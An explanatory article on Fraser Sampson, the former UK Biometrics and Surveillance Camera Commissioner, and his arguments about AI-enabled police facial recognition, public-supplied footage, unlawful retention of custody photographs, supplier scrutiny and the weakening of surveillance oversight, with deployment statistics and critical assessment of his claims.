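# Fraser Sampson on AI surveillance and police accountability in the UK

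## Fraser Sampson, his office and police facial recognition

Fraser Sampson, a British lawyer and former police officer, was the UK's first combined Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, from March 2021 to October 2023. He argues that artificial intelligence lets the police search images from almost everyone's cameras, while law and oversight still deal mainly with the cameras that police forces and councils run themselves. He wants the police to answer for their use of facial recognition in proportion to what the technology can do, but does not want it banned.

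Biometrics, in the everyday sense and roughly in Sampson's, are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face, fingerprint, DNA profile, voice or gait, that can identify a person. Police law uses a narrower definition. When MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him to define the word in February 2023, he replied that it depended on whom you asked, and that for the government, in the context of policing, it covered only fingerprints and DNA (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The difference mattered to his job because Parliament had based his powers on the narrower definition, which excludes faces.

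### From police officer to Commissioner

Sampson joined West Yorkshire Police on leaving school, later served with British Transport Police, and then became a solicitor specialising in policing law, conduct and governance. In a blog post from his first weeks in office, *Appointment of Professor Fraser Sampson* (2021), he also lists managing the Blackstone's manuals that officers study for promotion exams, a doctorate on digital accountability in law enforcement, and several years as chief executive to police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who hold forces to account and whose oath he drafted.

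Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that surveillance technology threatens privacy, free speech and the freedom to gather in public. He added that the state also has a duty to protect people from inhuman treatment, so a police force that could have used the technology to save someone but did not may have to explain why.

Until 2021 two part-time commissioners shared the work. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decided to give both jobs to one full-time commissioner, and Sampson started on 1 March. He attributed the change to facial recognition, because a camera that can identify faces is both a surveillance camera and a biometric device, and so fell under both jobs. The two jobs remained legally separate, and that November he described himself to a police audience as "2 commissioners in one pair of shoes" (*Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner speech at the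 National ANPR Conference*, 2021).

Sampson was appointed for two years while ministers decided what to do with the office's functions. They settled on a bill that would have abolished the office, and in February 2023 they reappointed him to cover the time until it passed. The bill was then delayed. Sampson gave practical reasons for leaving in his *Letter of resignation* (2023), dated 1 August. He wrote that he had always told officials he would be abroad for much of late 2023, and the new timetable ran into the following spring. He left on 31 October. The letter does not read as a protest, but he was blunter in an interview as he was leaving, Computer Weekly's *Outgoing police tech watchdog warns of declining oversight*, where he said he had been shocked by how little police and councils knew about their own equipment, including where it was and what it could do.

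Sampson later became professor of governance and national security at CENTRIC, a research centre on terrorism and organised crime at Sheffield Hallam University. He is also a non-executive director of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops. As of late 2026, William Webster is the Commissioner.

### What the Commissioner could and could not do

Both posts come from the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which gave them very different powers.

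The biometrics half of Sampson's job was close to a judge's. The police must ordinarily destroy the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people who have not been convicted, and the Commissioner oversaw two exceptions. One is the national security determination, in which a chief officer decides to keep the biometrics of someone who seems to threaten national security. Each determination lasts up to five years and can be renewed without limit. Section 20 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires the chief officer to send every such decision to the Commissioner with reasons. If the Commissioner finds the retention unnecessary, and the police have no other lawful ground for keeping the material, he may order its destruction, a power Sampson called his red button.

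The power matters because the person concerned never learns of the decision and so cannot contest it. The Commissioner seldom used it. Sampson reports in *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics* (2021) that his predecessor reviewed more than 800 determinations in 2018 and 2019, asked for more information on 10% and ordered destruction in 2%, or about sixteen cases. By 2023 Sampson was seeing 50 or 60 a month and letting nearly all of them stand, sometimes after an argument. He sent one back because the chief officer had cited the person's "clear and strong faith" as a reason. The low rate of destruction could mean that the police choose their cases carefully, or that a reviewer who sees only the police's own account of the intelligence has little basis for challenging it. Sampson's evidence leans towards the second explanation, since he said he could take a case no further if the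 chief officer had written the reasons properly.

The other exception covers people the police arrest for a serious offence but cannot charge, often because a frightened victim withdraws. A chief officer may ask the Commissioner for consent to keep the suspect's DNA profile and fingerprints for three years. Here the suspect does hear of the application and may reply to it.

The Commissioner had a statutory duty to monitor everyday police retention of DNA and fingerprints, but no power to give orders about it. Sampson visited forces, asked questions and reported. This duty did not cover facial images, although press accounts of the job sometimes include them. The Home Office acknowledges in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that police use of facial images, unlike DNA and fingerprints, has no specific statutory oversight.

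The Commissioner's powers over cameras were weaker still. They rested on the Surveillance Camera Code, the statutory code of practice for open camera use by police and local authorities in England and Wales. Under the Act, those bodies must "have regard to" the Code. Breaking it is not in itself an offence or a ground for a lawsuit, though a court hearing another claim may take the breach into account. The Commissioner was to encourage compliance, review how the Code was working and advise on it. He could not fine anyone or order a force to switch a system off and, according to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *About us* page, he could not carry out inspections. Shops, landlords and other private operators could follow the Code voluntarily. It did not cover household cameras.

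Sampson was left to rely on publicity. He said he had his "voice and a keen urge to find an attentive audience", and he routinely published his letters as soon as he sent them. Asked whether he needed more, he said the police had co-operated on DNA and fingerprints and he had not yet found the lack of powers a problem there, but cameras were a different situation. He added that it would help if the people he questioned knew there was an "or else". The government now proposes such a threat. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promise a new watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.

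### How police facial recognition works

British police use facial recognition in three ways. In each, software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with others on file.

Live facial recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist as they pass a camera. The watchlist is a set of images of people the police are looking for, which officers select from a much larger collection for each deployment. It may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, and missing or vulnerable people. Under the definitions in the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the professional body's guidance for forces, the process starts when a passer-by enters the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where the image is good enough to use. The software finds her face in the video and computes a biometric template, a numerical description of its features. It then compares this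 template with that of every image on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If no score passes a set threshold, the system deletes her data at once.

If a score passes the threshold, the software issues an alert. An operator and an officer on the street compare the two images and judge whether they show the same person, allowing for factors such as poor light, a head covering or a lowered face. They may dismiss the alert. Otherwise the officer stops the person and finds out who they are. According to the Home Office's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the alert does not justify an arrest, and the officer still needs the usual reasonable grounds. The force destroys the watchlist after the operation.

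Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in a stored image with a database after the event. The image may come from a street camera, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media. The main database is the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it every month. The software returns possible matches, a trained operator compares them by eye, and an investigator checks any match the operator confirms against the rest of the evidence. According to the official *Summary* (2025) of tests on that system, police treat a result as intelligence, not evidence. Of the three uses, this one is the most directly relevant to Sampson's claim, because the footage can come from anybody's camera.

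The third kind, operator-initiated facial recognition, is a phone app. If an officer doubts the identity of someone they have stopped, they can photograph the person and check the photo against custody images on the spot, without an arrest. By late 2025 only South Wales Police and Gwent Police used it.

### Thresholds and false alerts

The software scores how similar two faces are, which does not prove that they belong to the same person, and somebody has to set the threshold score that triggers an alert. A false alert wrongly identifies a passer-by as someone on the watchlist. A missed alert occurs when a person on the watchlist walks past and the system does not flag them. With the same software and the same crowd, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed ones.

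In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. With the threshold at 0.60, on a scale from zero to one, the software picks out nine of the ten and wrongly flags two people who are not on the list. At a lower threshold of 0.55, it finds all ten but wrongly flags twenty people. At 0.70, it wrongly flags no one but misses four of the ten.

The example also shows why published error rates need careful reading. The College of Policing calculates the false alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. At the lowest setting above, that rate is only 0.2%, even though twenty of the thirty alerts are wrong. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second figure, because the first measures the risk that a random passer-by will be wrongly flagged.

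The Home Office cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, of the live facial recognition software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The tests found an 89% chance of spotting a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert for each passer-by, with 10,000 images on the list. A longer list makes false alerts more likely, because each added image is another one that a stranger could resemble. At the worst rate, a crowd of 60,000 would produce ten false alerts, though the Home Office says street results have been far better.

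The laboratory has recommended a threshold of 0.64, which the Home Office has adopted, according to Biometric Update's 2026 article *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Some police systems run at 0.6, and forces can lower the setting without asking a judge. A threshold for one product does not apply to another. The laboratory tested a rival system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at settings of 50, 55 and 63. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at 55 and 63, but does not extend that finding to 50.

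Police chiefs faced this trade-off in 2024. The laboratory had found that the search software on the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which co-ordinates the forces, raised the threshold. The bias fell sharply, but the share of searches that returned any possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found from internal documents that forces complained of losing leads and the council reversed the change a month later. Those percentages count possible matches, right or wrong, so they don't measure how many useful leads were lost at the higher setting. Setting the threshold is a policy choice as well as a technical one, and police chiefs made it largely out of public view. The Home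 Office says that forces can start using a replacement algorithm in 2027.

Human review catches some errors, but it burdens the person under review. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime in London, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, after the Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified him.

### Where Sampson sets out his views

In office, Sampson gave speeches, answered questions from parliamentary committees and wrote annual reports. The first report to cover both parts of his job came out in February 2023. Since leaving office, he has written a 2025 book chapter and a regular column for Biometric Update, a trade news site. The chapter's online manuscript has unfinished footnotes and misdates the 2012 Act, so it is more reliable as a source for his opinions than for the law.

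His position has changed little across these sources. In the 2021 conference speech, he sorts surveillance questions by what is technologically possible, what is legally permissible and what people find acceptable, and he does the same in a February 2026 column, *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many questions*. In 2023 he told Parliament that the more the police could do with surveillance technology, the more important it would be to tell citizens what the police were not doing with it. Sampson (2026), in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, makes the same demand of the bodies that supervise the police.

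## How AI turns separate cameras into pervasive surveillance

Sampson argues that people film almost constantly with doorbells, dashcams and phones, and that the police ask them for the footage after a serious incident. The police used to be limited by how many hours officers had to watch it, but AI search removes that limit. Once devices can also share and combine their footage, cameras that nobody planned as a network start to work like one. In a Guardian interview in October 2023, his last month in office, Sampson borrowed the word "omni-surveillance" to describe a society in which somebody's camera is watching almost everything.

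### Images from the citizen

Sampson (2022), in *Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner speech at NPCC CCTV Conference March 2022*, told his police audience that a force's first public message after a crime was now often an appeal for images, where it used to be an appeal for witnesses. He said the police needed images "from" the citizen as well as "of" the citizen, and drew on hundreds of sources, most of them privately owned. Sampson (2025) makes this shift central to his case in *Policing, AI and the New Surveillance Relationship*. He says anyone can now buy sunglasses with a built-in camera, fly a drone from a phone or see who is at the front door from another continent, which until recently only intelligence agencies could do.

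This makes the police dependent on the public's goodwill. In the 2022 speech Sampson warned that people whom the police have alienated, for instance by keeping photographs in bulk, may not help when a detective needs their dashcam footage. He also warned that footage from the public may be unreliable or sent in to mislead. People who supply footage also take a risk. In two cases from the 1990s, courts accepted that householders who let the police watch suspects from their homes were in much the same legal position as informers and faced the same danger of being identified and suffering reprisals. Sampson considers it an open question whether that reasoning covers someone who sends in a doorbell clip.

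In *Emerging technology and emergency surveillance or vice versa?*, Sampson points to BluLink, a tool that the Australian state of New South Wales announced in 2024. It will let people who call the emergency number stream live footage from their phones to the police control centre.

### From public appeal to AI search

Sampson's chapter gives no worked example of AI searching footage from the public, so this one is invented. Someone stabs a man outside a railway station at ten on a Friday night and runs. The police appeal for footage, and 150 households and drivers send in two hours each, 300 in total. An officer watching at normal speed for seven and a half hours a day would take forty working days to finish. In the past, detectives would have watched footage from the few nearest cameras for the minutes around the attack and left most of the rest alone. Because the police were short of time,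 everyone else in the footage had a kind of privacy that no law gave them.

With video-search software, an officer can search all 300 hours for a running man with a red rucksack and get clips the same morning. One clip shows his face clearly enough for a retrospective search, which produces a possible match. The officer then searches for him earlier in the evening and learns which pub he came from and whom he met there. The same search would work on anyone else who walked down the street that night, including people whose only connection with the crime is that they live nearby. If the force keeps the footage, officers can run more searches with very little extra effort.

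British police routinely appeal for footage and run face searches on stored images. Sampson's argument depends on a step between the two, in which software sifts everything the public sent in, but he documents that step much less well. He was worried about it while in office. *Watch This Space* (2023), a bulletin from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, describes a letter he sent to three ministers that July about surveillance cameras and AI, and links his concern to how quickly readily available systems can search data. The police are also moving in this direction. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Mark Rowley, the commissioner of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), plans more AI analysis of CCTV footage. These sources support the claim that the police can search in this way, or soon will, but they don't show how often the police do it.

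Sampson overstates the last step, in which devices share and combine what they hold. He writes that a smart device gets better at finding everyone each time it looks for him. The Met's live system doesn't work this way, because it keeps no unmatched templates to learn from. Picture quality is another obstacle. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), describing the Met's live system, reports that CCTV images are not accurate enough to use.

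### "All-encompassing" facial recognition and zoemetrics

In his exit interview with Computer Weekly, Sampson warned that Britain could slip into "all-encompassing" facial recognition. He gave a benign example, in which a vulnerable person goes missing and the police have a few hours to find one face among many. They can now fairly easily switch on facial recognition across a whole town's linked cameras. But once a force can do this, the public cannot easily tell whether it also does so on other days, or what happens to the data.

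Poor results can also lead to more surveillance. Critics complain that live facial recognition rarely catches anyone dangerous, and the police answer that they have hardly used it and must use it more to prove its worth. Forces also announce where and when they will deploy it, so Sampson expected wanted people to stay away. That becomes an argument for using it covertly, at which point, he said, "it becomes very sinister".

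Sampson worries about more than faces. He coined the word zoemetrics for the remote measurement of any sign of life that might identify a person, such as a voice or a way of walking. His Biometric Update column *Transplanting biometrics in police CCTV may create Frankenstein effect* adds heartbeat, and another column there, *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics and policing*, adds lip-reading spectacles and Wi-Fi routers that can detect people through walls. Private parties may also supply such data. Sampson cites a report that a supermarket gave its delivery drivers DNA kits so that the police could profile people who spat at them.

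This is the most speculative part of his case. To identify a man by his walk, the police need an earlier recording of it. They have custody photographs for faces, but Sampson points to no similar collection of walks or heartbeats. It is easier to accept the practical warning in the *Frankenstein* column that if the police mishandle live facial recognition, the public will be harder to persuade about everything that comes after it.

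### What the deployments show

Police use of live facial recognition has grown quickly since Sampson left office. According to *England* (2026), a survey by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the government announced ten vans for seven forces in 2025. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more, enough for every force in England and Wales to have at least one. In May the Met used the technology at a protest for the first time.

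The Met has also begun using live facial recognition without vans. From October 2025 to March 2026, it used remotely monitored cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people who walked past. The Met plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

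Other deployments can be compared with this one. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives totals for the year to September 2025. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports figures for Westminster, Computer Weekly for six deployments in early 2022, and Statewatch, quoting the Guardian, for Essex. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, gives the final results of a trial at London railway stations. The ratios below are rounded, and because most of the face counts are minimums, the true ratios are probably a little higher.

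| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | Faces per arrest | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, six deployments, early 2022 | 144,366 | 8 | not given | 18,000 | – |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | not given | 18,800 | – |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 10 | 3,100 | 300,000 |
| Met, Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | not given | 6,800 | – |
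| Met, Croydon fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 173 | 1 | 2,700 | 470,000 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | no arrests | 500,000 |

The Met's figures for the 2025 calendar year, which overlap with those for the year to September, are similar. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts.

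Faces per arrest measures how many faces the police scan for each arrest. It does not show how serious the offence was, whether a conviction followed, or whether officers could have found the same person by knocking on a door. It also varies with the place and the watchlist. Police scanned two and a half times as many faces per arrest in Westminster, with its tourists, as in Croydon. The figure includes repeat passes, so a shopper who walks by at every deployment is counted each time.

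The number of faces scanned per false alert measures the risk to a random passer-by, which is very small on these figures. It does not measure how many wanted people the cameras missed, or whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the make-up of the crowd. If everyone who passes is equally likely to set off a false alert, at least eight in ten would involve black people by chance about one time in 18 if half the crowd is black, but only about one time in 13,000 if a fifth is. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, so the ten cases are not yet proof of bias, but they are a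 reason to publish the make-up of both the crowds and the watchlists.

The Croydon results count against Sampson's prediction that people who knew they were wanted would avoid a camera the police had advertised, because officers made about seven arrests per operation there. His complaint that the police are not looking for nearly all of the people they scan fits the figures well, even in Croydon.

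The pilot is weaker evidence for the drift to pervasive surveillance than it may look, because the police were adding their own cameras rather than connecting cameras owned by others. The cameras were on only while officers were in the street, and staff compiled the watchlist at most 24 hours beforehand.

### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

The Met says crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences it classes as violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Officers arrested people wanted for serious crimes, and 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon. The cameras may therefore have contributed to the fall in crime, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much.

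The Met's announcement compares Croydon before and after the cameras but not with a similar area without them, so other causes could explain the drop in crime. The Met chose Croydon because crime there was high, and unusually high crime often falls by itself. Each deployment also brought extra officers onto the high street, who might have deterred thieves without the software. London's murder rate was falling in the same period. Police were also using facial recognition in the earlier year, when Croydon was already among the areas of London where they used it most, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026). If the Met's rate of one arrest every 35 minutes refers to the time the cameras were running, they ran for about 100 hours, or a little over 2% of the six months.

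The Met did not release the full evaluation when it announced these results. Independent research comparing police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice found no clear evidence of benefits, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*.

### The railway trial

British Transport Police ran 18 deployments at London stations between February and July 2026, at a cost of £320,786 for equipment and staff. The system raised one alert, which was wrong. At Croydon's rate, scanning half a million faces would have led to about 180 arrests. That gap is too large to be bad luck, and the watchlist probably explains it. Transport for London, which runs the Underground, says the list covers only serious and high-harm offences, such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. In EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, the police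 said they had deliberately set a high bar for the offenders they were looking for. A short list of dangerous people is easier to justify than a long one, but the police still have to scan everyone who passes, and they find fewer people.

Sampson commented on the final figures in the Guardian in late September. According to Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian summary of the Guardian's report, he said that a deployment's success depends on a combination of factors, including the site, the time of day, the watchlist and the chance that the people on it will be there. Carter quotes him contrasting stations with shops, where success means that known offenders stay away: "Success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught." He added that the police had to show that each deployment was appropriate,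 proportionate and necessary.

The trial failed by Sampson's own test. But he has an interest in the comparison, as a director of Facewatch, whose customers are shops. In 2023 he criticised the police for relying on deterrence instead of arrests, but he now accepts deterrence as the measure of success for retailers. Shopkeepers and police do have different jobs, but it is no easier to show that a camera reduced shoplifting than that it reduced street crime.

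What happened next looks much like the pattern he described in 2023, in which weak results lead to wider use. By June the cameras had scanned 330,000 faces without one correct alert. In August, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, the force extended the trial to November and expanded it to the Underground, beginning at Victoria. The force said it wanted to assess how the technology performs on a railway. That is a reasonable aim for a trial, provided that some result would count as a reason to stop.

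### Private cameras and innocent people

Most private cameras have no link to any police network, which is an obvious objection to the omni-surveillance argument. A doorbell camera in Leeds does not check callers against a watchlist, and the police cannot watch through it at will. Sampson's reply is, in effect, that they don't need to, because they can appeal for footage after an event and use software to search it as if it had come from one system. This works only for retrospective searches, and owners can refuse to share a clip or may already have recorded over it. The police therefore don't have a single live network, but they may still be able to reconstruct someone's evening afterwards. Some private cameras do run live facial recognition, but against lists of their own. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Scotland's separate watchdog, says high street retailers and supermarkets there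 already use it widely to look for suspected shoplifters.

The other common objection is that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to worry about. Sampson argued against this in his third month as Commissioner, in the blog post *If you've done nothing wrong…* (2021). His reasons, which he restated in the 2025 chapter, vary in strength.

Sampson's best point is that databases and software make mistakes, and the person they wrongly pick out then has to disprove the record. This happened to Shaun Thompson, the anti-knife-crime campaigner. The harm is usually smaller. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the Met's yearly figures, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Those six still had to account for themselves, although they had done nothing wrong.

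Sampson is also right that "wrong" has no fixed meaning. He asks whether it includes speeding, missing work or breaking lockdown rules, and notes that the rules may change after the cameras are installed. The Met already uses watchlists for more than finding people it wants to arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were complying with the law, as far as the police could tell. Many people will think those stops were justified, but they can't be defended on the grounds that only wrongdoers need worry.

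Sampson's other reasons are weaker. He says the argument reverses the presumption of innocence. That reasonably describes what happens to someone after an alert, but nearly everyone else walks on without having to prove anything, and the prosecution must still prove its case in court. He says an innocent defendant facing a flawed computer record may find it safest to plead guilty. That can happen, but the danger is more remote here because a facial match is only a lead. He also says the police take any objection to surveillance as a sign of guilt, but he supports this only with an analogy to asking for a lawyer and gives no evidence.

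None of this fully answers the strongest case for the cameras. In 2020 Cressida Dick, then head of the Met, said that concerns about her image, and those of other law-abiding people, passing through the system "and not being stored" felt much smaller than the public's expectation that the police would protect them from "a knife through the chest". Sampson treats this as the same fallacy because Dick refers to law-abiding people. But Dick is weighing a slight intrusion on many people against a terrible harm to a few, which doesn't require assuming that the innocent have nothing to lose.

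Sampson gives a better answer in his 2022 speech, which is that people who believe the state is watching may decide not to speak, protest or travel, whether or not anyone stores their data. Nobody has measured that loss, and it would not appear in any count of false alerts. Opinion polls don't settle the question either. The Met reports that 85% of Londoners support its use of the technology to keep them safe, and in an Opinium poll reported by EC1 Echo, 72% want the public to have a say in how it is used. Dick's comparison also needs an estimate of how many stabbings the cameras prevent, and the arrest totals do not provide one.

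## Where law and oversight fell short

### What the Surveillance Camera Code leaves out

Parliament provided for the Surveillance Camera Code in 2012 to supplement data protection law, because the police and councils that run cameras in public places can also investigate people. Fussey and Webster (2023), in *Policy Review*, write that the code covers fixed cameras, drones, number plate readers and body-worn video, from the decision to buy a system to how staff use it.

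All of these are official cameras, and Sampson objects that the Code contains nothing on how the police should share, keep or use footage from the public. After a stabbing, for example, a force can consult the Code about footage from a council camera, but not about doorbell clips from neighbours. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that there were no real rules for such material beyond internal guidelines on keeping data.

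The Data Protection Act 2018 applies to personal data that police hold, whoever filmed it, so a force needs a lawful purpose for keeping a clip and must not keep it longer than necessary. But the general law lacks detail. For example, it doesn't settle whether a force may run a face search on everyone in a street's footage to solve a burglary, or only to solve a murder.

Ministers wanted to leave surveillance cameras to data protection law. Sampson replied that facial recognition is "no more just data protection than DNA profiling is just chemistry", because it matters whether the body handling the data can also arrest people. He added that data protection law covers only the living. His main example was the case of David Fuller, a murderer who filmed himself abusing bodies in mortuaries, but that case has little to do with police cameras. He had a more relevant example in the police officers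 who lost their jobs for photographing murder victims and sharing the pictures.

Sampson tried to widen the Code with little success. When the government revised it, he asked for a short sentence telling operators to act ethically, but did not get it. He suggested that the government adopt the Code for its own buildings, and said retailers increasingly asked him how they could follow it. According to Computer Weekly's *Police tech needs clear legal rules, says biometrics regulator*, he wrote in his first combined annual report that private companies own most of the country's biometric surveillance capability and the police get access by contract, so new rules should cover everyone involved.

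The same report describes the national number plate system as almost completely unregulated. The Code does apply to number plate cameras, so Sampson's complaint is better read as being about the whole network's lack of a statutory basis. Fussey and Webster expected the network to record about 100 million readings a day from 2024. Sampson worried that a system for tracing vehicles could now also show who was travelling together and how often, though he did not object to the police using it.

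### The custody photographs

The police have had a ruling to follow on custody photographs since 2012, when the High Court found that the Met was unlawfully keeping photographs of people who were arrested but never convicted. Computer Weekly's *UK police have ‘culture of retention’ around biometric data* reports that the court ruled this way because the force treated these people like convicted offenders and because its six-year retention period was disproportionate. The court allowed the police a reasonable time to revise their policy, "to be measured in months, not years".

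Sampson quotes this accurately in his 2025 chapter, but in his evidence to Parliament he applied the deadline to deleting the photographs, which makes the ruling sound stricter than it was. The difference does little to excuse the police. More than ten years later, he told the committee that they still held "probably several million" such pictures, and he has put the 2023 figure at well over three million. The Home Office could not say how many there were. If there were three million, they were about one in six of the 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Any search of the whole collection could suggest an unconvicted person as a match.

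The police and the Home Office answered that the database could not delete records in bulk, so staff could not erase all the photographs of unconvicted people together. Part of the difficulty is identifying those photographs, because the system needs to link each one to the outcome of the case. Sampson said that Northern Ireland, which has a single force and a clearer link between investigations and their outcomes, did not have this problem.

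Sampson rejected the defence on legal grounds. In *Catt v UK*, the European Court of Human Rights had refused to let a state excuse unlawful retention by citing a flaw in a database it had built. He accepted that the technical problem was real, but said it was "of the country's and the police's making" and that the people in the photographs should not suffer for it.

Software was part of the problem, but Sampson told the committee that he had also found a "non-deletion culture" on every visit to every force. Officers treated records as deleted, retained or "not deleted", as if the last two were different. Some forces in Yorkshire and the Humber told people leaving custody that they could ask for their photograph to be removed, but most forces he visited only referred them to a website. Few people are likely to visit the website on the day the police release them, and those who distrust the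 police have less reason to think that asking will work.

The police were understandably cautious about deleting photographs, since an officer who deletes one may later have to explain why it was missing from a murder inquiry. But when Caroline Johnson, an MP on the committee, asked for research on how often wrongly kept records had helped to solve or prevent a crime, Sampson knew of none. So the police could not show that keeping the records was useful, and a court had already ruled the practice unlawful.

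The police knew about the problem. Sampson's predecessor, Paul Wiles, had raised it with MPs in 2019. In February 2022 Lee Freeman, who led on records management for the National Police Chiefs' Council, warned other chief constables that they risked being sued over the potentially unlawful retention of an estimated 19 million images. His figure matches the size of the whole database, so it probably includes images of convicted people too. In October 2023, the month Sampson left, the police and the Home Office began a national programme to manage the photographs consistently.

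The next annual report, for the year to March 2024, found that forces were still keeping pictures of people they had arrested but never charged, and using them, possibly for facial recognition. For its article *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, Computer Weekly asked the Home Office how the programme was going and got no reply. There is little public record after that, and in late 2026, fourteen years after the ruling, there is still no reliable public count of how many of these photographs the police hold.

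### Hikvision and other suppliers

Sampson also thought the police asked too little about the companies they bought from. He was mainly concerned with Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer. He asked it whether it accepted that abuses were taking place in Xinjiang, where China is thought to have held a million Uyghur Muslims in camps, and what part the company had played. By February 2023 he had been waiting two years for an answer.

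He concluded that the company must be controlled by the Chinese state, because any other supplier would have rushed to deny involvement. That is a lot to infer from silence, which could also reflect legal advice or a wish to protect sales in China. The episode is better evidence of how weak his own position was, since a company could sell surveillance equipment to British public bodies and ignore the official responsible for overseeing its use.

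Hikvision also asked for time to consider one of Sampson's letters before he published it, and he refused. He said the company wanted him to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Hikvision denies. He told the committee that a trade magazine, Security Journal UK, had cut a paragraph about Hikvision from his article because the company was its main advertiser. He withdrew the article and published it elsewhere.

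Sampson took his concerns about Hikvision and other surveillance firms to ministers, and the government agreed to remove such cameras from its most sensitive sites. Fussey and Webster count this among his office's successes. He then asked why equipment that was too risky for those sites was acceptable in schools, libraries and swimming pools. When police forces replied that they had broken no procurement rules, Sampson answered that the rules might be wrong. He also said that police chiefs agreed with him in private but issued prepared statements in public.

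Hikvision's record in Xinjiang matters mainly to the question of whom Britain should buy from, but secrecy at the Japanese company NEC affected people on British streets more directly. South Wales Police used NEC's facial recognition software, and the company would not disclose enough about it for the force to test it fully for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that NEC might have commercial reasons for this, but held that the force still had its own duty to check. Independent testing, such as the National Physical Laboratory's, now partly solves the problem, because a laboratory can measure a system's errors without learning how the company built it.

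### The attempt to abolish the office

In November 2021 the government proposed to move Sampson's functions to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. He called the idea ill-conceived and argued that if his judge-like decisions on DNA and fingerprints had to move, they should go to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance.

Ministers accepted that point in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill but made no such provision for cameras. The bill would have abolished both the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Code without transferring the work to anyone. The official reason was that fewer regulators would make it easier for people to know where to go. Sampson told Parliament that the Code was "on death row", which left him little reason to spend his team's time improving it.

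In October 2023, days before he left, Sampson called the government's plans to abolish biometrics safeguards "shocking" and "tantamount to vandalism", according to The Record's *UK government accused of ‘vandalism’ over abolishing biometrics safeguards*. On the same day, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised the British public the most advanced AI protections in the world.

Sampson's criticism accompanied the full report by Fussey and Webster, who had interviewed more than 20 regulators, police representatives and other specialists. They found that much of the office's value came from work that no statute required. The office certified camera systems, advised buyers, set up an independent advisory group on number plate cameras, and wrote guidance on facial recognition that police chiefs adopted. One interviewee said the bill, which would have abolished the office, "just deals with extinction".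 It would also have ended the Commissioner's duty to report to Parliament on cameras.

Sampson's office commissioned the study, and Webster now holds the post it defended. The authors say they worked independently, and Webster was not appointed until two years later, but people who specialise in surveillance oversight are likely to value it. They also wrote that facial recognition was still rare in Britain mainly because of the safeguards in the Code, but the technology later spread while the Code was still in force.

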